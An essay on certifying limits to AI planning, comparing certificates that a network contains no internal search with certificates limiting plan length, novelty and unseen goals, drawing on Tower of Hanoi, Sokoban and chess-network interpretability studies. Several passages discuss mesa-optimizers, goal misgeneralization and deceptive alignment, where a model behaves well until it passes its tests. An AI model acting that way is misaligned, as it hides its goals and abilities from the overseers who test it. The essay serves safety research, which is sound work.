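# Limiting what an AI system can plan instead of ruling out search inside it

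## Search, learned rules and what a certificate claims

Many worries in AI safety concern planning, because a system that can string hundreds of actions together toward a goal can do far more good or harm than one that only answers the question in front of it. People who build or oversee such systems would therefore like some assurance about how, or how far, a system plans. One proposal is to look inside the system and certify that it contains no search, meaning no process that draws up several plans and picks the best. A rival proposal does not restrict the system's internal workings and instead certifies a limit on ability, for example that the system cannot carry out plans beyond a stated length or plans for goals outside its training. Others trust neither assurance and would limit how large a system developers build or how long it runs. The dispute is about what makes planning dangerous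 and what anybody can check, and it becomes confused when people use "plan" and "search" interchangeably.

### Plans, search and policies

Research on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes round a walled grid onto marked squares, helps distinguish planning from search. The player cannot pull boxes, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. Earlier researchers had reported that a small neural network, which learned the game by trial and error, plans its moves, but they had not made clear what they meant by planning. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) defines both terms. A plan is a sequence of future actions, whether the system recalls it from memory or works it out on the spot. Search is a way of deciding in which the system generates several complete or partial plans, evaluates the outcome it predicts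 for each, and selects the plan with the highest value. The evaluation can be rough, but competing plans must exist inside the system, so a system that holds a single plan and keeps amending it is not searching.

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) had drawn a similar line in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They define an optimizer as a system that searches internally for outputs, plans or strategies that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. Whether something is an optimizer, they argue, depends on its internal structure and not on its input-output behaviour. In their example, a bottle cap keeps water in the bottle very reliably, but its designer did the searching and the cap itself runs no algorithm.

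Every system that acts has a policy, the rule or network that maps a situation, and sometimes a stated goal, to the next action. Some policies search, comparing possible actions each time they act. An amortized policy did its optimizing during training and chooses an action at run time without that comparison. The term comes from accounting, where it means spreading a cost over time. Here, the large amount of computation done once in training is spread over every later use. A chess program is searching if it works through the tree of possible moves before each turn, and it is amortized if it uses a network trained on millions of games to produce a move in one pass. Strong game-playing programs often combine the two, with a network proposing moves and a search checking them.

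An amortized policy need not contain anything a programmer would recognize as a method. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) studies how language models do arithmetic and attributes their answers to a "bag of heuristics". *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) summarizes the mechanism as a small set of neurons, mostly in the middle and later layers, that each respond to particular patterns in the numbers, with many combining to produce the answer. When researchers switch those neurons off, arithmetic collapses but many other abilities remain largely intact. Below, "heuristic bundle" means a network whose behaviour comes from many learned rules of thumb like these, each triggered by particular situations.

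### The Tower of Hanoi

The French mathematician Édouard Lucas invented the Tower of Hanoi in 1883. A stack of n disks, largest at the bottom, stands on one of three pegs, and the player must move the whole stack to another peg, moving one top disk at a time and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Size fixes the order of the disks on each peg, so an arrangement is determined by which peg each disk is on. There are therefore 3^n arrangements, or 27 for three disks and 59,049 for ten. The shortest solution takes 2^n − 1 moves.

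One program that solves the puzzle starts from the opening arrangement and lists every arrangement one legal move away, then every new arrangement one move beyond those, and so on, recording the route to each, until it reaches the finished tower. This is search in the sense above. Each route is a partial plan, its predicted outcome is the arrangement at its end, and the program picks the route that ends at the target. No arrangement is more moves from the start than the finished tower, so with ten disks the program lists at least 58,025 of the 59,049 arrangements before finding it.

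A different program alternates two fixed rules. It moves the smallest disk one peg round, always in the same direction, and then makes the only legal move that leaves the smallest disk alone. There is at most one such move, because nothing can go on top of the smallest disk, and between the other two pegs only the smaller top disk can move. Somebody has to choose the direction beforehand. The smallest disk goes first to the target peg if the number of disks is odd, and to the spare peg if it is even. After that, the program only has to keep track of which rule comes next.

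To move three disks from peg A to peg C, the rule program makes seven moves: the smallest disk to C, the middle one to B, the smallest to B, the largest to C, the smallest to A, the middle one to C and the smallest to C. The search program gives the same seven because the shortest solution is unique, a fact that *Fibonacci-like sequences for variants of the tower of Hanoi* (2022) traces to Lucas. With ten disks both programs print the same 1,023 moves, and nobody can tell from the printout alone which program produced it.

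Following rules like these can solve very long puzzles. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) gave these two rules to a small commercial language model, one step at a time. In each call, the model received the previous move and the current arrangement, and had to return the next move and the resulting arrangement. For every step, the system collected answers until one led every other by three votes, discarding any that were too long or in the wrong format. It completed all 1,048,575 moves of the 20-disk puzzle without a mistake. The votes measure only agreement between answers, and no part of the system judges whether a move brings the tower closer to completion. However, within a single answer the model sometimes lists the moves open to the other disks and rules out the illegal ones, which could count as a search one move deep under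 a strict reading of the definition.

Suppose the three disks start on A again, but the target is now to have the smallest and largest disks on A and the middle disk on B. This takes three moves: smallest to C, middle to B, smallest back to A. The search program needs only the new target and finds this route almost at once. The rule program makes the first two moves correctly but then moves the smallest disk to B, because its direction never changes. It goes on to build its tower on C without ever reaching the target. Reversing the direction does not help. From a tower of three, the two directions together take the rule program through 15 of the 27 arrangements. From a tower of ten, they take it through 2,047 of 59,049, about 3.5 per cent. The length of the plan does not cause this failure, since the same program can make a thousand moves without error.

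Additional rules can also handle arbitrary targets without search. Romik's *Shortest paths in the Tower of Hanoi graph and finite automata* (2008) covers the general problem of getting from any arrangement of disks to any other. The difficulty is deciding how to move the largest disk that has to change pegs. In a shortest route, that disk moves either once, straight to its new peg, or twice, by way of the third. An earlier method by Andreas Hinz computes the length of both routes and takes the shorter. Romik replaces the comparison with a finite-state machine, a device with a few internal states that reads its input one item at a time. It reads the positions of the disks in the starting and target arrangements, from the largest disk down, and determines whether one move or two is needed after reading 63/38, or about 1.66, disks on average. A simple procedure then fills in the remaining moves.

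By the Sokoban definition, Hinz's method is a search, though it compares only two candidates, and Romik's machine is not. Both produce shortest routes, which can differ only when two routes tie. Romik compared the candidates once, on paper, for every case, much as the designer of the bottle cap did the searching for the cap.

### What a certificate contains

Any safety certificate has a claim, the conditions under which the claim holds, and evidence for it. All three are easy to state for the rule program. The claim might be that, from a full tower of n disks, the program reaches at most 2^n different arrangements. The conditions are that there are three pegs, the code is unchanged, and no other program alters its moves. The evidence is a short proof that the starting position determines every later move, because the smallest disk always moves in the same direction and the moves in between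 are forced.

That claim is about what the program can do. A certificate of this type is a competence certificate, an assurance that a system cannot succeed at a stated class of planning tasks more often than a stated rate. A mechanism certificate is an assurance that a system lacks a certain internal process. One stating that the rule program contains no search would also be true, but it needs different evidence. The printout of 1,023 moves cannot show that search is absent, because the search program prints the same thing. Tests on odd targets are not much better, since Romik's machine passes them without searching. Somebody has to examine the system's internals and understand them, which takes a minute with two rules and is far harder with a network. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* lists neurons that clearly affect the answers but that it could not match to any heuristic. They may be heuristics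 as well, but nobody has shown it.

It is easier to show that a system can do at least a certain amount (a lower bound) than that it can do no more (an upper bound). One success establishes a lower bound. The 20-disk Tower of Hanoi run, for example, shows that a system of that design can carry a plan through more than a million steps. An upper bound covers every way of running the system, including ways nobody has tried, but a failure shows only that the system failed when run in a particular way. Before the million-step run, experimenters had asked leading language models to write out whole Tower of Hanoi solutions, and success fell to zero beyond five or six disks. Small errors compound, so a model that errs once in a hundred steps will usually fail within a few hundred. A certificate that language models cannot get past six disks would have rested on solid experiments, but it would have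 been wrong about a weaker model working one step at a time with a vote at each step. The certificate should have limited the claim to models writing out whole solutions.

Researchers have tested both kinds of claim on the Sokoban network. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues showed that it contains a plan. A simple statistical model that reads the network's internal activity predicted its pushes 50 steps ahead with over 90 per cent accuracy, and when the researchers altered that activity, the pushes often changed to match. They also reported, with low confidence, that the network does not search. They found no value attached to competing plans, and the extra thinking time a level required did not track the work a standard search algorithm needed to solve it. Here too, failing to find a search is weaker evidence than finding one, because the researchers may have looked for the wrong thing. They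 also measured a limit on the network's ability. It had trained on 10×10 boards, and a version adapted to larger ones solved every plain zig-zag level up to 15×15 and none from 16×16 upward, however long it had to think.

A year later, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) analyzed the same network in more detail in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. They described a search that extends paths forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, prunes those that hit obstacles, and lets the strongest path suppress its rivals. When they cut the connections responsible for this suppression, two rival paths stayed active. When they multiplied the weights that extend paths by 1.4, the network solved a 40×40 level.

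How much this undermines the certificates depends on how one would have worded them. The limit at 15×15 still holds if its conditions include unaltered weights, though that condition is only as good as the control over who can alter them. The claim about search is harder to defend. It would have to rely on the objection that the strength of a path's activity is not quite the "value" that the 2024 definition requires. The 2025 paper concedes that this strength differs from an ordinary estimate of future reward, but an assurance that depends on such a reading is weak.

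A certificate that the rule program contains no search would be true, and it would reassure people who think search is dangerous because it can find plans that nobody foresaw. But the same program carries out a million moves in order, so a limit on the length of its plans would be useless. A limit on the goals it can reach would be tight and easy to prove. A search program that can look only three moves ahead would fail any test for the absence of search, yet it could never find a plan of four moves. A heuristic bundle is harder to judge than either program, since it may hold thousands of rules that no person wrote or can list. Those rules might work like the two fixed ones, which fail as soon as the target changes, or like Romik's, which reach any target by a shortest route. A certificate that the network contains no search would be true in both cases.

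## The case for certifying that a network contains no search

A certificate that a network contains no search is worth having if the danger of planning comes from search. Hubinger and colleagues gave the best-known argument that it does. Training searches through possible settings of a network's weights, and it may settle on a network that itself searches. They call the training process the base optimizer and a network that searches a mesa-optimizer. The two can work toward different objectives. Programmers choose the base objective, which is the score that training rewards, but they don't choose the mesa-objective, which is whatever objective inside the network happened to produce high scores during training.

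Suppose an agent learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward in every training maze, so training does not favor either goal. In a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, the agent might navigate competently to the red objects.

Hubinger and colleagues argue that search makes this worse because the base objective has no further influence once training ends. A network that searches chooses its actions using its own objective, so when circumstances change it keeps pursuing that objective and can find new ways to achieve it. They compare this with evolution, while warning that the analogy is loose. Plants carry out heuristics that evolution selected, but humans also plan, so they can build computers, which evolution never selected them to do, and decide not to have children, which is failure by evolution's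 objective. A network of heuristics may also go wrong in an unfamiliar maze, but on this view it is more likely to blunder than to pursue the wrong objective effectively.

### Computation at run time

Another argument for fearing search is that a searching system, or direct optimizer, compares plans at run time. Faster hardware or more time lets it compare more plans, and the best of them may look nothing like any plan it chose before. In principle, a chess program given only the rules and no example games can become arbitrarily strong this way.

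Extra computation for an amortized policy goes into training, where it brings the network's answers closer to a dataset D of good answers. If every answer in D is within human ability, a perfect match gives answers of human quality. The policy's behaviour in a new situation depends on how the network generalizes, and the hope is that it stays close to what D contains. If it does, developers could predict much of the policy's behaviour before deployment from the data they trained it on. They could not do this for a direct optimizer, whose behaviour can move arbitrarily far from its past behaviour as it gets more computation.

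According to this argument, the way developers trained a network cannot show that it is safe. For some problems, the best way to match good answers is to solve the problem, so training an amortized policy may produce a direct optimizer inside it, known as a mesa-optimizer. People who accept the argument therefore want to look at the weights.

### What a fact about structure would add

The agent in the red-door mazes passes every test that uses red doors. Testers can add blue doors, but they cannot add variations they have not thought of. A fact about the network's structure would not depend on which mazes they tested. If the weights contain no search and nobody changes them, the network will not search even in mazes that nobody has built yet.

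Hubinger and colleagues also describe a case in which good test results are almost no evidence that a network is harmless. A sufficiently capable mesa-optimizer with the wrong objective might learn to behave as though it had the right one, which they call deceptive alignment. Testers would see good behaviour from both this network and a harmless one. Examining the internals might distinguish them, since only the deceptive network contains a search for ways to reach some other objective.

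If developers could reliably get the certificate, they would also not have to check that the mesa-objective matched the intended one, because there would be no mesa-objective. Hubinger and colleagues say that preventing mesa-optimizers from arising might make it unnecessary to align them. A limit on ability would not remove the need to check the objective, because a system that can plan only ten steps ahead may still plan toward the wrong one.

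The case rests on two claims: that the coherent pursuit of an objective comes from search, and that somebody can show that a network contains no search. Hubinger and colleagues assume the first. They call the assumption reasonable but say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for coherent objectives, and there are examples of organized bad behaviour without search. The second claim falls to interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained networks, and researchers have tested it most thoroughly on two games.

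### The plan inside the Sokoban network

The Sokoban network is a useful test because nobody built planning into it. It has about 1.29 million weights, no programmed model of the game and no search procedure around it, so a developer might reasonably have described it as amortized.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a network of the same design. They counted a system as planning only if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. To look for plans, they used linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a network's internal activity. Their main probe used the activity for one square of the board to predict which way the agent would next push a box off that square, if at all. It had only 160 adjustable numbers, too few to work out the puzzle on its own, and it did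 far better than a similar probe given only the board. When they drew the predictions as arrows on the board, the arrows mostly joined up into routes from boxes to targets.

A probe can pick up information that a network holds but never uses, so Bush and colleagues also interfered with the plan. They built levels with a short route and a long route to the same end. Without interference, the agent took the short one. They then added to the network's activity the pattern that the probe associated with "never" at squares along the short route, and the pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. When they did this in the third layer, the agent walked the long way in 98.8 per cent of cases and pushed a box the long way in 80.6 per cent. With random patterns of the same size, the figures were 27.8 and 4.1 per cent, though the first varied widely from one random pattern to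 another. The results were weaker for boxes in the first layer, at 56.2 per cent against 31.5 per cent with random patterns. The levels were all small and handmade, with 25 designs of each type in eight orientations.

Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) tried similar interventions on difficult ordinary levels. Changing the plan for a box made the box move in the intended direction 49.3 per cent of the time. Some failures occurred where the new direction would have left the box stuck. When the researchers tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any worked without trapping the box, the success rate rose to 82.5 per cent. When they imposed a poor plan and then stopped interfering, the network usually formed a better one and followed it, which a stored list of moves could not do.

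The network also uses extra time, which the argument about computing power treats as the mark of a direct optimizer. Bush and colleagues made their agent stand still for five steps at the start of each level, and the plan they decoded improved over the additional rounds of computation. Taufeeque and colleagues noticed that their agent sometimes walks in a circle early in a level without touching a box, although every step carries a penalty. The decoded plan improved faster during these circles than at comparable moments without them, and forcing the agent to wait six steps first removed about three quarters of the early circles. However, six waiting steps raised the success rate by only 4.7 per cent, and beyond sixteen steps the rate fell back slightly, whereas a chess program keeps improving when given a faster computer.

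In 2025, Taufeeque and colleagues read the plan directly from the network's memory, without needing probes. The memory has 96 channels, each a grid of numbers the size of the board, and 59 of them record parts of paths. Erasing what those 59 carried over from earlier steps cut the solve rate by 57.6 per cent. Doing the same to the other 37 cut it by 10.5 per cent, and to 37 path channels chosen at random, by 41.3 per cent. Based on these results and the mechanism that makes rival paths compete, the researchers claim that their network is an agentic mesa-optimizer, of which there was no known example when Hubinger and colleagues wrote.

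The researchers also found a harmless form of the gap Hubinger and colleagues had predicted between the training objective and the network's own. Training deducts 0.1 points for every step, but the strength of a path's activity does not reflect its length. The network prefers short paths because each path grows only a few squares per round of computation, so a short one usually connects box and target first. The researchers exploited this to make the agent take the longer of two routes. The claim that the network is a mesa-optimizer depends on counting path strength as an objective that it explicitly represents.

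### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is the strongest chess engine built around a neural network. The network normally works inside a tree search, but it can also choose a move by itself in a single pass. Playing this way, it reaches a rating above 2,600 on the chess site Lichess. The network is a transformer, like most language models, with about 109 million weights, and it handles the 64 squares of the board much as a language model handles the words of a sentence.

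*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a chess-playing network considers future moves. The researchers collected about 22,500 puzzles that the network solves and a smaller version of it does not. In one of them, White gives up a knight, a pawn captures it, and White checkmates with a rook. The researchers changed each board slightly so that the best move was different, ran the network on the altered board, and copied its activity for one square into a run on the original board. If the network's answer changed, its activity for that square must have held information it needed.

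The square where the third move would land was unusually important. Copying its activity reduced the odds of the correct first move, on average, by enough to turn a 50 per cent chance into 13 per cent. Among the other squares, excluding the altered square and the one where the first move lands, the largest effect averaged a drop from 50 per cent to about 37. One component of the network carries information from the third move's square to the first move's. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting a single number in that component to zero, out of some 1.5 million of the same kind in the network, was enough to turn 50 per cent into 18 or less. A probe predicted the third move with 92 per cent accuracy, against 15 per cent for the same probe on a network with random weights.

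Jenner and colleagues called this look-ahead because they had followed only one line of play in each puzzle and had not tested whether the network compares several, which they said one might call search. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found traces of the fifth and seventh moves, though the seventh was hard to decode and seems to be near the limit. He also studied 609 puzzles for signs that the network considers alternative lines. When he corrupted the squares that mattered to one line, the network often switched to the other. This is good evidence that the chess network generates several plans. The 2024 Sokoban definition of search also requires a network to score its plans, and Cruz's result leaves open how, or whether, the chess network does this.

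*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) casts doubt on how far the look-ahead determines the network's move. The researchers examined which move the network would choose at each of its 15 layers if the later layers contributed nothing. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer chose the winning move but the final output was a different move. Nearly half of these puzzles end in checkmate. The look-ahead mechanism worked much as usual in them, but 87.3 per cent required a sacrifice, and late layers favour safe play. When the researchers adjusted the network's activity to give less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7 per cent of the 8,648 puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same adjustment led it to solve 519 that it had previously failed and fail 129 that it had previously solved. The researchers ran these causal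 tests on only one network, and they do not know how it implements the bias towards safe play.

This result gives some support to mechanism certificates, because looking inside the network revealed an ability that its outputs hid. Testers who saw only the final moves would have concluded that the network could not find these checkmates, yet a small adjustment brought out most of them. But the result also weakens the link between mechanism and behaviour on which the certificate relies. The network contains look-ahead, and in thousands of positions it plays as if it had none. People cannot infer what a system will do from the presence of an algorithm, and they should be equally cautious about inferring it from the absence of one.

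### From finding search to excluding it

These are all findings that something is present. Researchers can show that a network looks ahead by identifying one mechanism and one set of positions in which it operates, but to certify that it never searches, they must rule out every mechanism that could amount to search, for every input.

The Sokoban studies show how easily a negative result can mislead, since the 2025 analysis found competing paths that the 2024 probes had missed. *Searching for Search* (NicholasKees and janus, 2022), a post on the AI Alignment Forum, had described this problem. Experimenters may want to know whether a network proposes candidate solutions, but they test whether it proposes them in a form their probe can read, so a negative result is only weak evidence that it proposes none. Positive results can mislead too, since a probe for king safety in chess might be tracking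 something correlated with it, such as the number of pieces left on the board.

The choice of inputs is a separate difficulty. Jenner and colleagues picked puzzles in which look-ahead was likely, and they do not claim that the network uses it everywhere. Cruz found that the component so important in their study matters most when the opponent captures on the square where the first move landed and the third move goes elsewhere. It mattered much less in other types of puzzle, so someone who had sampled only those could have reported in good faith that the component did little. Evidence of this kind comes from a list of test positions, just as evidence from behaviour does. An assurance can therefore cover untested inputs only if the evidence comes from the weights themselves, which are the same for every input.

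In 2025, Taufeeque and colleagues partly explained their Sokoban network from its weights, and they found the same kinds of connections in four others they had trained separately. They could not say what 21 of the 96 channels do. This gap does little to weaken a claim that the network contains search, but it matters for a claim that it contains none, because search might be hiding in those channels, which make up about a fifth of the network's memory. Leela is about 85 times larger than the Sokoban network, yet only about as large as the small version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019.

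NicholasKees and janus give reasons to expect little search in transformers. Information passes through a fixed number of layers and cannot loop back, which rules out long chains of reasoning in a single pass. The layers also do not share weights, so a network that needs to evaluate ten positions one after another would have to learn the evaluation ten times. These are good reasons to doubt that a transformer runs a deep tree search in one pass, but they do not exclude a shallow search or a wide one that handles many candidates in parallel. They also do not apply to the Sokoban network, which reuses the same layers several times before each move and keeps a memory between moves.

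A certificate about the network may also miss the search that matters. A language model can write out ten options, rate each and choose the best, even if no search occurs while it produces any one word. Leela's engine searches outside the network, and Sandmann and colleagues found that with enough search the engine recovers the checkmates that the network drops. The certificate would have to cover the whole running system, and many useful systems would fail it because they search by design.

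### Whether a clearer definition would help

Part of the trouble is that the word "search" is unclear, and NicholasKees and janus admit that they do not really understand the question when they ask whether a system is searching. Textbook algorithms generate candidates and score them, but people often do neither. A process that picks one solution out of 2^N possibilities has done N bits of optimizing, and comparing candidates is only one possible source of those bits. Strong chess players remember real positions better than weaker players do because they group pieces into familiar patterns, and they lose this advantage when the pieces are placed at random. Their way of representing the board rules out most possible arrangements before any comparison begins. People also search among constraints on a plan instead of among plans. Somebody planning a distant holiday knows that it will involve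 a flight and a trip to the airport before choosing where to go, and a chess player looks for threats that any good plan must answer. A researcher looking for a list of competing plans would miss this kind of search.

A definition wide enough to include such cases would also have to cover gradient descent, which repeatedly modifies a single option, and binary search, which starts with every option and discards half at each step without scoring any individually. These methods have little in common beyond starting from some set of options, updating it repeatedly and ending with one. An image classifier does roughly the same when it narrows a picture down to a label, and people don't consider it dangerous for that reason. Some researchers have concluded from this that search may be too confused a concept to be worth looking for. They would instead look for its component steps, such as evaluating,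 comparing or eliminating options, which are easier to define.

That conclusion seems too strong for the research, since researchers learned a good deal from the Sokoban and chess studies without an agreed definition, but it is harder to reject for the certificate. The 2024 Sokoban definition is clear enough to classify most simple programs, and a certificate could adopt it. But it deliberately leaves out a system that keeps amending a single plan. Such a system might accept a new objective and produce better plans the longer it runs, which were the reasons for fearing search. A network could therefore contain no search under this definition and still have every property that the certificate was meant to exclude.

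The alternative is to define search by the feared properties. NicholasKees and janus point toward one of them with retargetable search, in which the target is an input and the rest of the machinery can work with any target. The other would be that plans improve as computation increases. Both are much clearer than "search", and researchers could test for them without knowing what a candidate looks like inside a network. However, both describe what a system can do when given a new goal or more time, so a certificate written in these terms would be a competence certificate. For example, Romik's finite-state machine for the Tower of Hanoi accepts any target arrangement and compares nothing, so it would fail a certificate against retargetable systems despite containing no search.

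Looking for component steps avoids some of this confusion, and finding a step that scores plans inside a network would usefully warn its developers. Failing to find one would leave the developers in no better position than the 2024 Sokoban researchers.

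## The case for certifying limits on the plans a system can find

A network can steer skillfully toward a bad outcome without doing any search. For example, a small network could be trained to land a spacecraft on the Moon, where a landing pad is any patch of ground between two flags. Every pad in training happens to be red. The network might learn three rules: if red ground lies to the left, fire the right thruster slightly harder; if it lies to the right, fire the left one slightly harder; if it lies directly below, ease off both equally. These rules would land the craft safely throughout training, but at a site with blue pads and a red crater, they would steer it smoothly into the crater. The network never compares plans, so a certificate that it contains no search would be correct but would not rule out this failure.

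Even if a few thruster rules could never do serious damage, rules of the same form could call powerful subroutines, such as one that proves theorems and another that computes the fastest route to Paris, and choose between them by surface features of the situation. People who think search is the danger answer that computing the fastest route is itself a search, so the whole system is still an optimizer whose objective changes from case to case. They think a researcher could read a fixed list of cases without much trouble, and they worry more about systems in which the choice of case depends on the system's own earlier optimization, perhaps many layers deep.

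Even on this answer, the fault can still lie outside the search. The route-finder can work perfectly while some rule sends it to the wrong city, and a researcher who checks only what the route-finder optimizes would miss the problem. The two sides still disagree about whether a system with no search anywhere could become capable enough to be dangerous. Those who focus on search doubt it but are unsure, and it depends on how well bundles of heuristics handle new situations.

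*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gives a real example, using a game that Matthew Barnett had suggested two years earlier. A maze contains keys and chests. Each key can open any chest but works only once, and the agent earns a reward for every chest it opens. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so an agent that headed for keys did well. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent usually collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Occasionally it steered toward the pictures of collected keys in the corner of the screen and spent the rest of the game trying to pick those up.

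Nobody showed that this network searches, and it may not need to, since a rule such as "follow the wall until a key comes into view, then go to it" would produce much of the same behaviour. Langosco and colleagues point out that an agent can pursue the wrong goal without being a mesa-optimizer, and that their experiments do not demonstrate a mesa-optimizer.

The worry about planning therefore applies even without search, as long as a system's abilities carry over to new situations and its goal does not. Langosco and colleagues contrast such a system with one whose abilities also fail. An incapable system can cause accidents, but one that capably pursues the wrong goal can use its abilities to bring about arbitrarily bad states. A competence certificate would guarantee that, beyond some point, the system's failures come from a lack of ability, without examining its goal.

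### Whether safety is a question about behaviour

A general argument also supports stating the assurance in terms of what a system does. It was first made about goal-directedness, the degree to which a system acts as if it were pursuing a goal. People want to know whether less goal-directed systems would be safer and whether they could still do useful work, and both answers depend on behaviour. Suppose one system looked up its responses in an enormous table and another deliberated like a person, but the two acted identically in every possible situation. They would be equally safe and equally useful. A property meant to predict safety and usefulness should therefore be the same for both, so its definition should refer only to behaviour.

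One objection is that this inference is backwards, because goal-directedness might be one of several causes of dangerous behaviour, as anger is one cause of punching. Two equally angry people can differ in how dangerous they are because one is tired and goes to bed. This doesn't show that anger is just a pattern of punching, and a person can feel angry without showing it.

A more practical objection is that testers see only a sample of a system's behaviour, and knowing how it works inside helps them extrapolate from that sample. The Go program AlphaGo searches through possible continuations, but its value network, which estimates who is winning, plays very well without that search. It would be hard to tell the two apart from a record of moves, yet knowing which one is playing helps to predict its moves in positions nobody has observed. Two finite systems that behave identically on every input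 but work differently inside may never exist, and a definition built around such pairs would be a poor guide to real systems.

The reply separates defining a property from finding out whether a system has it. The system's behaviour in all situations defines the property, but examining the source code or weights is usually the only practical way to work out that behaviour. *Goal-Directedness and Behavior, Redux*, which restates the position after this exchange, adds that people care about goal-directed systems because of a range of possible behaviours, and that even a structural definition would have to pick out structures that lead to those behaviours.

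I think the objections succeed against the original argument as a theory of goal-directedness, but they weaken the case for competence certificates much less.

 

A certificate's claim can be about a system's behaviour even if the evidence for it comes from the system's internals, as in the proof about the Tower of Hanoi rule program. The harm a certificate should prevent is something the system does, so a claim about actions describes that harm directly.

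Deception is harder to deal with, because a system with a goal may act harmlessly until it has passed its tests. *Goal-Directedness and Behavior, Redux* answers that the system must eventually act toward its goal to achieve it. That is true, but it doesn't help people who have to decide before then. A competence claim at least covers the right thing, because it concerns what the system can do, including anything it did not show its testers.

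### The exact form of the three limits

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, supply a useful notation. They describe an environment by its states, the actions open to an agent, and the probability that each action leads from one state to another. A goal is a list of conditions that the agent must meet in order, and its depth is the length of the list. An agent has failure rate δ on a class of goals if, for every goal in the class, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible policy. This guarantees a minimum of ability. A competence certificate needs a maximum:

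For every goal g in G with L(g) > n, P(success on g | C) ≤ ε.

Here G is the class of goals, L(g) is the number of steps in the shortest plan that reaches g, and C is the tools, time and prompting available to the system. The claim is that the system's probability of reaching any given goal in G that needs more than n steps is at most ε.

Each symbol requires a choice. G should contain only goals that a good policy would usually reach, because a system can meet the limit on goals that depend on luck, such as winning a lottery, without lacking any ability. The number ε also has to exceed what a system could achieve by accident. When Langosco and colleagues measured how often an agent picked up a coin in a platform game, they first worked out how often an agent that could not see the coin would run into it.

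The unit of length also matters. Solving the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks takes at least 1,048,575 moves, but the goal has a depth of one, because "eventually, every disk is on peg C" is a single condition. A limit on goal depth would place this puzzle among the easiest goals.

Time includes the number of attempts. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) defines a model's ability task by task, under a fixed budget of computation, and gives a rule for interpreting repeated failure. If a model fails all of 128 attempts at a task, the upper end of the 95 per cent confidence interval for its success rate is about 3/128, or 2.3 per cent. A system that succeeds 2.3 per cent of the time has about a 90 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in a hundred independent attempts. If a user can try a hundred times and recognize a success, ε has to apply to the hundred attempts together.

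A limit on novelty has the same form but a different condition on the goals. Let R be a reference set of plans, such as those in the training data or those people already know, and let D(g) be the distance from R to the nearest plan that reaches g. The claim is that the chance of success under C is at most ε for every goal in G with D(g) > d.

The choice of distance can decide the result. Suppose R contains Tower of Hanoi solutions for up to ten disks, and distance is the number of moves that must be added, deleted or changed to turn one plan into another. The 11-disk solution has 2,047 moves and the longest plan in R has 1,023, so the 11-disk solution is at least 1,024 changes from every plan in R. Yet anybody who knows the two rules would say the longer plan contains nothing new.

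Let T be the set of goals the system was trained to reach. The claim about unseen goals is that, under C, the system has at most an ε chance of reaching any given goal in G outside T. The boundary of T is hard to draw. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained small networks to reach particular objects in mazes, such as a red cross, and then placed each network in mazes with two objects, some with colours and shapes that had not appeared in any network's training. They gave each object a score for each network. In 89.7 per cent of held-out pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the network would reach more often. Shape usually counted for more than colour.

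The networks therefore made organized choices among objects that nobody had trained them to reach. The scores show which object a network reached more often, not how reliably it reached either. Whoever writes the certificate must still decide whether a black cross counts as an unseen goal for a network trained on red crosses. If it does, a network that has learned to walk through mazes to crosses will probably break the limit.

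### Two Tower of Hanoi programs under the three limits

The rule program and the search program from the opening section give opposite results on these limits. Suppose both start from a full tower and the search program can store a million arrangements. With thirteen disks or more, the search program can never find a plan of 8,191 moves, because it would first have to list the 1,586,131 arrangements closer to the start.

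| Limit | Rule program | Search program with room for a million arrangements |
|---|---|---|
| No plan of 8,191 moves or more | Breaks it: makes 1,048,575 moves with twenty disks | Keeps it |
| No plan that departs from the known tower solutions | Keeps it | Breaks it |
| With ten disks, no target except a full tower | Breaks it for 2,044 of 59,046 targets | Breaks it for every target |

The rule program's result on the last limit assumes that someone may choose its direction and that passing through a target counts as reaching it. Which program is more reassuring depends on whether length or novelty makes a plan dangerous.

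### Every goal in the class, or the average goal

The rule program reaches about 3.5 per cent of the unseen targets. If ε is 5 per cent, the program stays within the limit on average, but it breaks the limit as written above, which covers every goal, because it reaches 2,044 of those targets every time. An average over G describes only a randomly chosen goal, whereas a limit on every goal must hold even for the goal the system does best on, and someone with a purpose will choose that goal deliberately.

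The gap widens as the class grows. With twenty disks there are about 3.5 billion arrangements, and the rule program passes through roughly 2.1 million of them, or 0.06 per cent. A tester who tried 128 random targets would see no successes about 93 per cent of the time. The tester could then correctly report, with 95 per cent confidence, that the program's average success rate is below 2.3 per cent, even though the program can still finish the tower.

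When a system's answers vary from run to run, a tester needs 128 runs to bound its success rate on a single target at 2.3 per cent. Supporting the claim for every target this way would take about 7.6 million runs with ten disks and about 446 billion with twenty. Real goals do not form a finite list, so they could not all be tested.

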